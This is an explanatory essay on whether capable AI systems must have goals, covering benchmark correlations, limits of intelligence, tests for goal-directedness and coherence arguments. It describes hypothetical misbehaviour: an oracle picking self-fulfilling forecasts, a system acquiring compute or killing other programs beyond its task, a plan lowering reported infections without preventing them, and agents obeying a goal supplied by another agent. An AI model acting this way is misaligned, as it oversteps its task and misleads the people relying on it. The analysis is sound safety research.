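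Much of that agreement could reflect progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, whether or not the abilities are related. When Krakauer removed the trend associated with release date, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has also compared how different benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The small gap suggests that ability carries over between subjects. But Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations.

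Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. He also notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. The small differences that remain may be mostly noise, which would weaken the correlations even if ability were as general as before.

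After subtracting the general factor, he finds that the remaining scores on different benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as further evidence of specialisation. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores higher than the factor predicts on one benchmark has to score lower than predicted on others. More interestingly, scores on competition mathematics and graduate science still tend to rise together after the subtraction, as do scores on school arithmetic and short programs.

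None of Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests whether a model can carry out a long task with tools, so his 90% is little evidence of whether a model that does well on exams would also be a good agent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) addresses that question more directly. It reports one large component in benchmark scores and a much smaller second one, which its author first described as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models. In a comparison with random data, the second component was of borderline statistical significance.

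This is some evidence that skill at agentic tasks varies separately from general capability, but it isn't strong. Even a clear second component wouldn't mean that the two were unrelated, because the method makes each component uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The second component therefore describes how models differ after accounting for general capability. Two models of equal overall ability might differ in how well they use a computer, but a big improvement in overall ability would probably still make both of them better at it.

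### Models can improve together and stay uneven

A general factor seems to conflict with the evidence of jagged profiles, but the two measure different things. Consider three invented models.

| Model | Exam score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 70% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 15% |

The exam score predicts the planning score perfectly, and a single component would capture all the variation between the models, but Model C is still a terrible planner. We can use correlations between benchmarks to rank models, but not to show that a model with excellent exam results has reached a useful level at planning, let alone the human level that premise 1 requires.

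Some evidence fits this pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. Two Gemini 3 models ranked highest overall, but the systems had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, even though they differed in overall level. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system. The weakest included planning and simulating actions, and object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight. Comparisons between dimensions depend on how hard the test items were, and newer systems may have a different profile.

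Genewein and colleagues list similar weaknesses in current models, which struggle to learn continually, handle very long inputs and plan robustly. Yet they also mention that models have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Someone who knew only about these accomplishments might well predict that the same systems could learn a new job the way a junior employee does, which would be a safe prediction about a human who had done those things.

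Better evidence that a system can do X would come from testing it on X, or on tasks that demand the same abilities, with the tools and time it would have in practice. Even good cognitive tests are incomplete evidence. Morris and colleagues point out that researchers still need to establish that an AI model's success on tests designed around human cognition predicts its success at practical work.

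### Limits on what any intelligence can do

People also argue from definition that a superintelligence could cure ageing or build anything at all, because it is smarter than we are. Genewein and colleagues set a high standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so about ten times faster. But this is still a comparison with people. If those experts could not have cured ageing in their ten years, a system could outperform them without curing it.

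Several limits would apply to any intelligence. Some are physical, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to compute. Others are mathematical. For example, no program, however intelligent, can determine for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop.

Computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes as it grows, sets limits that matter more in daily life. Suppose a hospital wants to assign 30 nurses to 30 shifts. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to do it, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than eight million years. If all that matters is how well each nurse suits each shift, a standard method finds the best assignment almost at once without checking them all. Once the hospital adds rules about rest periods, weekends and who may work with whom, nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the best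 rota quickly in every case. An ASI might face the same difficulty, but this might not matter much, because the hospital can use a rota that is very good but not the best. More generally, Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity limits often concern the worst case and that approximate solutions often work well in practice.

Some of these limits are also unproven. Most experts believe that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it. A related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, concerns how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it produced by AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a refutation holds up, some searches could be faster than experts thought possible, but that would not prove that every problem with quickly checked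 answers can be solved quickly.

Missing information is a different kind of obstacle. If nobody tested a patient for infection on admission, a system may be able to estimate from other records whether she was infected when she arrived, but it can't recover a test result that never existed. More intelligence helps it use the available data better and choose what to measure next, but somebody still has to take the measurement.

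Physical experiments also take time. A trial that follows patients for a year after surgery takes at least a year, however quickly the system designs it and analyses the results. A good enough simulation could replace some trials, and running many trials at once would speed up the research as a whole. But Genewein and colleagues say that systems such as living organisms, economies and societies may be too complex to simulate precisely enough.

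It is hard to judge a particular technology from these general limits. Genewein and colleagues say that their list doesn't easily show whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate. In an essay summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often consider how capable AI will become but not how hard these things are to build. They recommend working out the engineering under stated assumptions about what the AI can do. This takes much longer than citing a definition, but readers can at least challenge the assumptions.

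The limits also don't guarantee that AI systems will stay near human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, especially when many systems work together. Many of the things people worry about are also well within the limits. For example, human criminals already break into banks' computers, which doesn't require a year-long clinical trial or a perfect solution to a scheduling problem.

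## What makes a system goal-directed

Step 3 of the four-step argument is that a system that reasons well must have goals. Checking this requires a way to tell whether a system has a goal. Researchers have proposed several tests, which sometimes give different answers. The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same four systems: a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 20°C, a chess engine, a question-answering model, and the same model in a loop with tools. In the loop, a *scaffold* (ordinary code around the model) carries out what the model writes, such as a command to edit a file, then gives the model the result and prompts it for the next step.

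### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. It works well for a chess engine. If you assume the engine is trying to win, you can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even if you know nothing about its code. The stance adds much less for a thermostat, because "it closes a switch below 20°C" predicts the heating as well as "it wants the room at 20°C" and is just as easy to use.

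The question-answering model is harder to classify. Describing it as trying to answer correctly predicts its answers well, but that description also fits a pure reasoner, and it gives no reason to expect the model to do anything between questions. For the model running in a loop, the assigned task predicts much more. If a command fails, you can expect the model to look for another way to do the same thing.

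Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts that the goals of calculators and compilers belong only to their users, but he finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also cites the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had supplied. People's requests alone would not have been enough to predict what those agents did.

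The stance relies on a sensible list of candidate goals. We have one for chess engines, because people build them to win, but not for a large neural network trained on much of the internet. With enough ingenuity, we can also find a goal to fit anything. For example, we could say that a stone at the bottom of a hill has the goal of staying there and achieves it perfectly.

### Goals as a combination of traits

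Another approach is to ask what kind of thinking a goal-directed system would have to do. One list in use among AI safety researchers has six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness: the system's picture of the world includes itself and the effects of its own outputs
- planning: it compares many possible courses of action, some of them long
- consequentialism: it chooses among them by how good their outcomes would be
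- scale: distant and long-term effects influence its choice
- coherence: its parts all work towards the plan it has chosen
- flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change

A chess engine plans, and it chooses moves based on the positions they lead to. But its calculations don't represent the computer it runs on, and its plans end with the game. A navigation app that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist. A question-answering system could lack several of these traits and still give superb answers.

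The list makes it easy to describe systems that are goal-directed in some ways but not others. But it has no rule for combining the six traits to decide whether a system is goal-directed overall, and some of the traits are hard to observe from outside.

The list of traits also differs from Bengio and colleagues' division into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. That division treats planning as part of intelligence, so under it a brilliant planner with no preference between outcomes has no goals. The list would count the same system as partway to being an agent.

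### Whether behaviour depends on its effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a causal test under which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further, so the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat holds the room at 20°C only while it is wired as its makers intended.

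We could test a chess engine by changing the rules so that the first player to lose every piece wins. An engine that searches ahead using the new rules will start giving its pieces away. One that has only memorised good moves will keep capturing pieces, so it fails the test however well it played before.

The test is especially useful for systems that answer questions. Suppose a fault in a hospital's ordering software makes the wards adopt the measures at the bottom of the advisory system's list and drop the ones at the top, and the system knows this. If someone asks it which measures prevent the most infections, a pure reasoner will give the same list as before, because the fault doesn't change which measures work. A system that chose its answers to reduce infections would reverse the list.

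The tester has to pick a question whose correct answer doesn't change when the fault is introduced. If the question were "What will happen on the wards after they receive your list?", the fault would change the correct answer, so a pure reasoner's reply would change too.

| | Does a goal help predict it? (Dennett) | Which of the six traits does it have? | Intelligence, affordances, goal (Bengio and colleagues) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) |
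|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | None to speak of | Almost no intelligence, one switch, a goal only in a thin sense | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, during a game | Planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility, all within the game | High intelligence at chess, legal moves, the goal of winning | Yes, if it searches with the new rules |
| Question-answering model | A little | It can describe plans; the rest depends on its training | High intelligence, text only, a goal only if training produced one | No, if it is a pure reasoner |
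| Model in a loop with tools | Yes | Planning and flexibility, on the scale of its task | All three, with the goal often coming from the user | Usually, if it sees the results |

The model and the scaffold that runs it in a loop may together pass the test, although the model alone would not. At each step the model might just be answering "What command should come next?" correctly, and the scaffold turns those answers into behaviour that responds to its own results.

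Whether the thermostat adapts also depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. Its manufacturer would soon redesign it if customers' rooms kept freezing, so the thermostat and its engineers together adapt, but the thermostat alone does not. For a trained model, the tester has to decide whether the training process counts as part of the system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to label the parts of the causal diagram by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer.

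### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random, and the other assumes that it tends to choose actions that serve a particular goal. The score is the amount by which the second way predicts better:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log₂ p_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

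- s is the situation that the system observes, and d is the action it takes.
- n is the number of actions available, so 1/n is the probability of d if the system chooses at random.
- p_β(d | s) is the probability of d if the system favours the goal with strength β.
- Σ adds up the system's decisions, and E takes the average over its actual behaviour.

For a single decision, the goal-based prediction is

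p_β(d | s) = e^(β × U(d, s)) / Σ e^(β × U(d′, s)), summed over every available action d′

where U(d, s) is how well action d can be expected to serve the goal in situation s. If β is zero, this prediction is the same as random choice. As β grows, the better actions become more probable, and a very large β predicts that the system always takes the best one. The formula uses whichever β fits the system's behaviour best, so that a clumsy system can still get some credit for trying. "Maximum entropy" refers to the way the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does at the goal.

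MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally often. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes the right way 90% of the time, the best value of β is about 1.1, at which the formula also predicts 90%. The score is then

0.9 × (log₂ 0.9 + 1) + 0.1 × (log₂ 0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
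|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the mouse is steering by the cheese rather than choosing at random. Ten choices at 90% give about 5.3 bits, which would typically turn even odds into about 40 to 1.

A mouse that avoids the cheese every time is clearly not choosing at random either, which explains the odd-looking last row of the table. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who prefers a negative score when the system does worse than chance can multiply the score by −1.

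The maximum score rises with the number of options. A system that always finds the single best of 32 chess moves gets 5 bits per move, while a thermostat that switches the heating on or off gets at most 1 bit per decision. But a thermostat that never errs reaches its maximum, just as a perfect chess engine does. The score measures the evidence that a system has a goal, not how cleverly the system pursues it.

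### What the score misses

The result depends heavily on which goals the tester thinks of. If the acting hospital system aims to lower spending and the tester measures only infections, the score may be close to zero, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

The tester can also make the opposite mistake. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. The stone at the bottom of the hill raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by testing goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, and they say that scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. For a system that answers questions, testing for effects on what its readers do next would be more useful.

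An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a tester could settle on the wrong goal. A program had to cross a small grid to a target while avoiding a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew it a square off course. When they enlarged the target, the program's goal-directedness score for reaching it fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming. They then had an algorithm search for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour, and the score stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest part of the target, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its path better than the goal it was built for.

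The score can also fail to distinguish a final goal from a step toward it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Computing the score also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, which is easy in a small grid but may be impossible for a system at work in a company.

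Any method that relies on behaviour alone also faces the problem that many combinations of goal and belief can explain the same behaviour. Levine describes a drone that delivers a pizza to the middle of a motorway. It may be trying to reach the customer with a map that mislabels the motorway as her address, or it may have a good map and a bad goal. If we already know the goal, we can often work out the beliefs. Suppose a doctor cares only about curing patients and must choose between two drugs for two strains of a disease. We can infer how effective she thinks each drug is from how common one strain has to become before she switches. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this idea to whole causal models of an environment.

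### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that separates these cases:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

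Suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest blocks in a set. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and a model that used its full measuring ability would average 17 cm. If its actual towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

The researchers tested each model's abilities by giving it parts of the task separately. For the tower, it had to estimate the height of a single block using a command that returned a slightly wrong measurement each time, so it needed to repeat the command to get a good estimate. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. A harder version also required the model to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong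 at random and stray passages from Wikipedia appeared among the updates. The last task combined building and measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then proceeded without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building the towers it was told to build, but did no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build.

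Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures a property of the models and not just a quirk of one puzzle. But every task involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing such a property would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. They also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the simulated world's responses. Newer models may well score differently.

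These scores measure only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that the companies may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times, so a model that stops early may be following that other objective. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have an ability without using it for an assigned goal, but it can't show whether any of the models had a goal of its own.

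### Looking inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with an examination of a model's internal activity, partly because a system may act on mistaken beliefs. They also cite a critique, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which they summarise as arguing that behavioural measures work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and multiple agents.

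GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, had to move through a maze on a square grid one step at a time, with the whole grid shown as text. It chose the best move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the finish, made no significant difference, so the model does not seem to have relied on habits such as "go right".

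It also handled a subgoal well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the finish in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the instruction. If so, an observer could mistake the association for a goal. The model also preferred a route with a useless key to an equally short one without. It reached the finish slightly less often when the key was there (71% against 76%), though with about 100 pairs of runs the difference could be due to chance.

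They trained *probes*, small programs that read particular facts from the model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the grid, square by square, with an accuracy of up to about 75%. It tended to blur the positions of the model and the finish, but its best guess was on average less than two squares off. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the errors came from a poor internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

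That figure would include some wrong moves that matched an inaccurate map by luck, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the finish on a grid with few walls. The share fell from 88% on the most open grids where the model made mistakes to 37% in full mazes, where there is usually only one good move.

Arghal and colleagues used another probe to read the model's upcoming moves. Just before the model began to reason, the best version recovered the exact sequence of its next five moves 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. This is evidence of some planning, although a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When they altered the activity at single layers, in the places where the probes had read it, the model's moves did not change. Altering every layer at once had an effect, but only at certain points in the text. They conclude that they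 have not yet established whether the internal maps and plans cause the behaviour.

### Whether an oracle is already an agent

Genewein and colleagues count a question-answering system as an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, and they are right in the wide sense of "agent". The system's answers can change what people do, which changes the facts that later questions are about.

But a printed tide table also has effects. Ships leave harbour at different times because of it, though nobody chose its figures to make a particular ship sail. An agent in the narrow sense selects its outputs for their effects, so having effects isn't enough to make a system an agent. Calling an oracle an agent therefore doesn't establish step 3 of the four-step argument without evidence of how the oracle arrives at one answer rather than another.

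The oracle that Genewein and colleagues worry about, which tries to minimise its *future* prediction error, does select its answers for their effects. Suppose a hospital manager asks for the probability that ward 6 will miss its infection target this month. If the oracle's forecast is 40%, she changes nothing, and the probability is 40%. If the forecast is 99%, she gives up on the ward and moves its infection-control nurse elsewhere, and the probability becomes 99%. Either forecast is accurate once she has read it. But a standard scoring rule penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and under this rule the average penalty is 0.97 bits for the 40% forecast and 0.08 bits for the 99% forecast. An oracle that selects answers to keep its future penalties low will therefore choose 99%.

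This case is also awkward for the idea of a pure reasoner. Either of the two forecasts would be correct, so selecting answers for correctness does not determine which one to give. The makers have to ask a more exact question, such as how likely the ward is to miss its target if nobody acts on the forecast. The answer to that is 40%, whatever the manager would do after reading it.

For most questions, the answer a system gives can't change the fact it is asked about. For example, no answer about how many infections ward 6 had last March can change how many there were. If training scores a system only against records of past events like these, the system can't lower its error by influencing anyone, though it might still acquire goals in some other way, depending on how training works.

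A test for selection by effects could use such questions. The tester would ask for last March's figure several times, changing only what the system is told about the reader. The reader might be an auditor who will close the ward if the figure is high, or a student who will do nothing. If the number changed with the reader's plans, that would be evidence that the system is choosing its answers for their effects. A change of tone would be much weaker evidence, since people write differently to auditors and students, and a model that has learned to imitate human writing would do the same.

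## Whether strong reasoning requires goals

Some people think we don't need to test a very capable system for goals, because anything that reasons well enough must have them. If they are right, getting better at answering questions would be enough to make the advisory hospital system start steering towards outcomes, whatever its makers intended. The best-known argument for this view comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and starts with the example of a person who keeps losing money.

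### The money pump

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose he has a mushroom slice and will pay one cent to swap any slice for one he likes better.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mushrooms | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| 2 | Pineapple | Onions | 2 cents |
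| 3 | Onions | Mushrooms | 3 cents |

He now has a mushroom slice again and is three cents poorer. He still prefers pineapple to mushrooms, so he will make the same trades again, and a thousand rounds will cost him $30. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. If he ranked onions first, pineapple second and mushrooms last, he would stop after two swaps. Any other ranking would also protect him, so the money pump gives him a reason to be consistent but not to prefer any particular topping.

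The argument about AI uses a stronger kind of consistency, which is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over every state s that the world might be in

P(s) is the probability the system assigns to state s, and U(a, s) is how much it values the result of action a in that state. Suppose the acting hospital system can buy a lock solution that is certain to prevent 15 infections, or a newer one with an 80% chance of preventing 20 and a 20% chance of preventing none. If its utility is the number of infections prevented, the expected utilities are 15 and 16, so it buys the newer one. If its utility is the square root of that number, they are about 3.87 and 3.58, so it buys the first. Each choice maximises expected utility, but for a different utility function.

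John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe a system as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: given any two options, it prefers one of them or is indifferent between them
- transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C
- independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead
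- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and refuse when the risk is large enough

The argument that capable systems have goals then runs:

1. A system that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done.
2. A highly capable system won't do that.
3. So a highly capable system maximises expected utility.
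4. So it has goals.

### What a money pump can force

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems that AI safety writers cite for the first premise and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Many results fit that description, but to support the first premise they would together have to cover all four conditions, and completeness is a problem.

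A system can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Suppose the acting system compares plan A, which would spare ten patients an infection, with plan B, which would bring forty operations forward by a month, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, making plan A $100 cheaper would lead it to prefer plan A. If it still prefers neither after the price cut, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

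There is a money pump for this case as well. Let A− be plan A at an extra cost of $100. The system might swap A for B and then B for A−, since neither swap goes against its preferences, and end up with a worse plan than it started with. But it doesn't have to make the second swap. Under a rule Thornley suggests, the system never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it refuses A− after giving up A. He shows that this rule blocks every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. The rule also never makes the system act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which swaps it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Such a system avoids the losses without maximising expected utility.

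The case for continuity is also weaker than the argument from the pizza example. A system that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and also pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. This may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

The second premise is doubtful too, because a capable system may lose less by keeping some inconsistencies than by removing them. A company's board can have circular preferences even if no director does. If three directors rank projects from best to worst as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies in competitive markets still vote this way. To profit from the circular preferences, an outsider would have to know about them and control which projects the board can choose from. Most people who cheat a company use false information or threats, which also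 work on victims with consistent preferences.

Perfect consistency also takes too much computing in complicated situations. Yudkowsky accepts this but suggests that people may be unable to spot the inconsistencies that remain in a very powerful system. That seems plausible, and it would justify using expected utility to predict such a system, if it has preferences at all.

### Whether maximising utility amounts to having a goal

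The step from maximising expected utility to having goals has a different fault. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Take everything that has happened so far, h, and a possible action, a, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the full score at every moment, whatever it does. On this definition, the pizza eater maximises his utility while paying out his $30, and the stone at the bottom of the hill maximises its utility too. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more natural example. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home. She ends where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

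If "maximises expected utility" covers every possible utility function, it is true of every system and can't be used to identify the ones to worry about. Shah disputes only the inference from intelligence to goals. He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems separately.

*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* found objections to Shah's conclusions, but none to his criticism of utility functions as a definition of goals. Several researchers have instead tried to narrow down which utility functions count. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests testing whether the goal gives a shorter way to predict the system than a description of its workings. Shah's construction fails that test because the utility function has to list everything the system will ever do. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* also describes an experiment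 by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, in which a program weighed the two kinds of explanation for movements in a small simulated world. The program classed going round in circles as the behaviour of a device, and going straight to a particular place as the behaviour of an agent.

With a restriction like this, the claim that a system maximises expected utility could be false, even if the system is intelligent. Some defenders of the original argument reply that training would soon remove a preference for running in circles, because training rewards systems for the results they get. They may well be right, but the reason to expect goals would then be that people trained the system on results.

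### Inconsistency as a pressure

Grace thinks Shah's reply proves less than people suppose, because consistency can make some behaviours more likely even if it rules none out. In her example, an AI assistant buys its owner a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evening visits that the $5 membership already covered. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sensible. But if the assistant actually values money and gym access, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to correct itself. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and an assistant that doesn't waste money may replace it.

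She expects such corrections to leave a system with much the same preferences, but with less conflict between them. An assistant that was inconsistent about gyms is more likely to start buying memberships shrewdly than to start wanting that exact sequence of purchases. And a system that no longer works against itself will pursue its preferences more strongly.

This seems right for systems that already have preferences. The strength of the pressure is unknown. Grace points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She concedes that the arguments don't obviously apply to something without preferences, though its makers' preferences might exert a similar pressure on it.

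That concession matters most for a pure reasoner. Suppose the advisory system says that measure A prevents more infections than B, B more than C, and C more than A. At least one of those statements is false, and the system can find and correct the error without wanting anything. It has no money to lose, although the hospital might waste some by following its advice.

Probabilities work the same way. If a forecaster gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, and bets on those numbers, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he loses 30 cents whichever way the coin lands. Thornley notes that arguments of this kind constrain only beliefs, not preferences. Even a system that never bets has a reason to avoid those probabilities, because they can't both be right.

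*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes training language models to be more consistent by giving them artificial problems and penalising answers that violate the conditions of such theorems. The method requires no human feedback. The paper develops one version for probabilities, one for preferences, and one for both combined. The makers of a pure reasoner could use the first alone. The other two would push a model towards choosing as if it had a well-defined objective, which may be useful in a purchasing agent but makes little sense in a system meant to have no preferences.

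### Solving hard problems

A second argument is that solving hard problems involves choosing thoughts for their results, much as an agent chooses its actions. Suppose a proof is twelve steps long, with twenty possible steps at each point. A program that tried every sequence would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ to check, which would take 47 days at a billion a second. If it could reliably pick out the two most promising steps at each point, it would have only 4,096. For much longer proofs, no practical amount of computing makes up for poor choices. A good mathematician makes such choices when she abandons lines of reasoning that lead nowhere, proves a minor result because she will need it later, and keeps returning to the theorem she wants to prove.

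In *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online supplement to the chapter "Learning to Want", Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. By "want" they mean that the AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They leave open whether the AI feels anything.

Soares had argued for a similar connection in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks long tasks, such as new, large-scale engineering projects, require the same persistence, because they involve getting a complicated world into one particular state despite surprises.

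By this definition, a system that pursues whatever its user assigns also wants things. That makes the claim easier to accept, but a goal that disappears when the user deletes the instruction is much less worrying than one that remains.

Suppose the hospital runs a year-long infection campaign by asking its advisory system what to do whenever something goes wrong, such as what the wards should use when the lock solution is late, or who should check the catheters after two nurses leave. If the answers are good and the staff follow them, the campaign will get round one obstacle after another, and the hospital and its system together will "want" fewer infections in Soares's sense. The system itself may only be answering questions. This doesn't contradict Soares, who claims a correlation, but it shows that success at a long task needn't depend on the model having the goal.

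### Steering a search and steering the world

Critics of the argument from hard problems also say that steering a search towards a proof differs from steering the world. The program in the example moves between unfinished proofs by taking logical steps, and it stops when a proof checker accepts the result. However good it becomes at this, it needn't prefer one state of a hospital to another. Similarly, a navigation app compares routes by destination and travel time, but this doesn't make it more inclined to get someone to drive.

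The distinction holds as long as the search considers only moves within the problem and success depends only on the answer, but either condition can fail.

A good problem-solver keeps track of what it doesn't know and how to find out. For a system that can only write lines of proof, this might mean proving a minor result first. If it can also run code and buy computing time, getting more processors becomes another useful step, and a system that is good at finding useful steps may find it. It would then be acting on the world, even if only to finish the proof.

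The makers may not realise that such a step is available. For example, a chess program's search might fill the computer's memory, so that the operating system shuts down other programs to make room. The chess program can then search further and play better. If its training rewards wins, it could learn to search very widely at the start of a game, and so shut down the other programs, without having any representation of them.

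Other problems are about the world. When a manager asks how to halve infections by next winter, the system has to search through possible futures of the hospital, and the best answer is the plan that would steer the hospital most effectively. The system may have no preference about whether anyone adopts the plan. But if the managers follow a plan too complicated for them to understand, they do little more than carry out the system's choices. If the question was about *reported* infections, the plan could include taking fewer cultures, which would lower the count without preventing infections, and the managers might miss that instruction among two hundred other changes. Patients could then be harmed even though the system has no goal.

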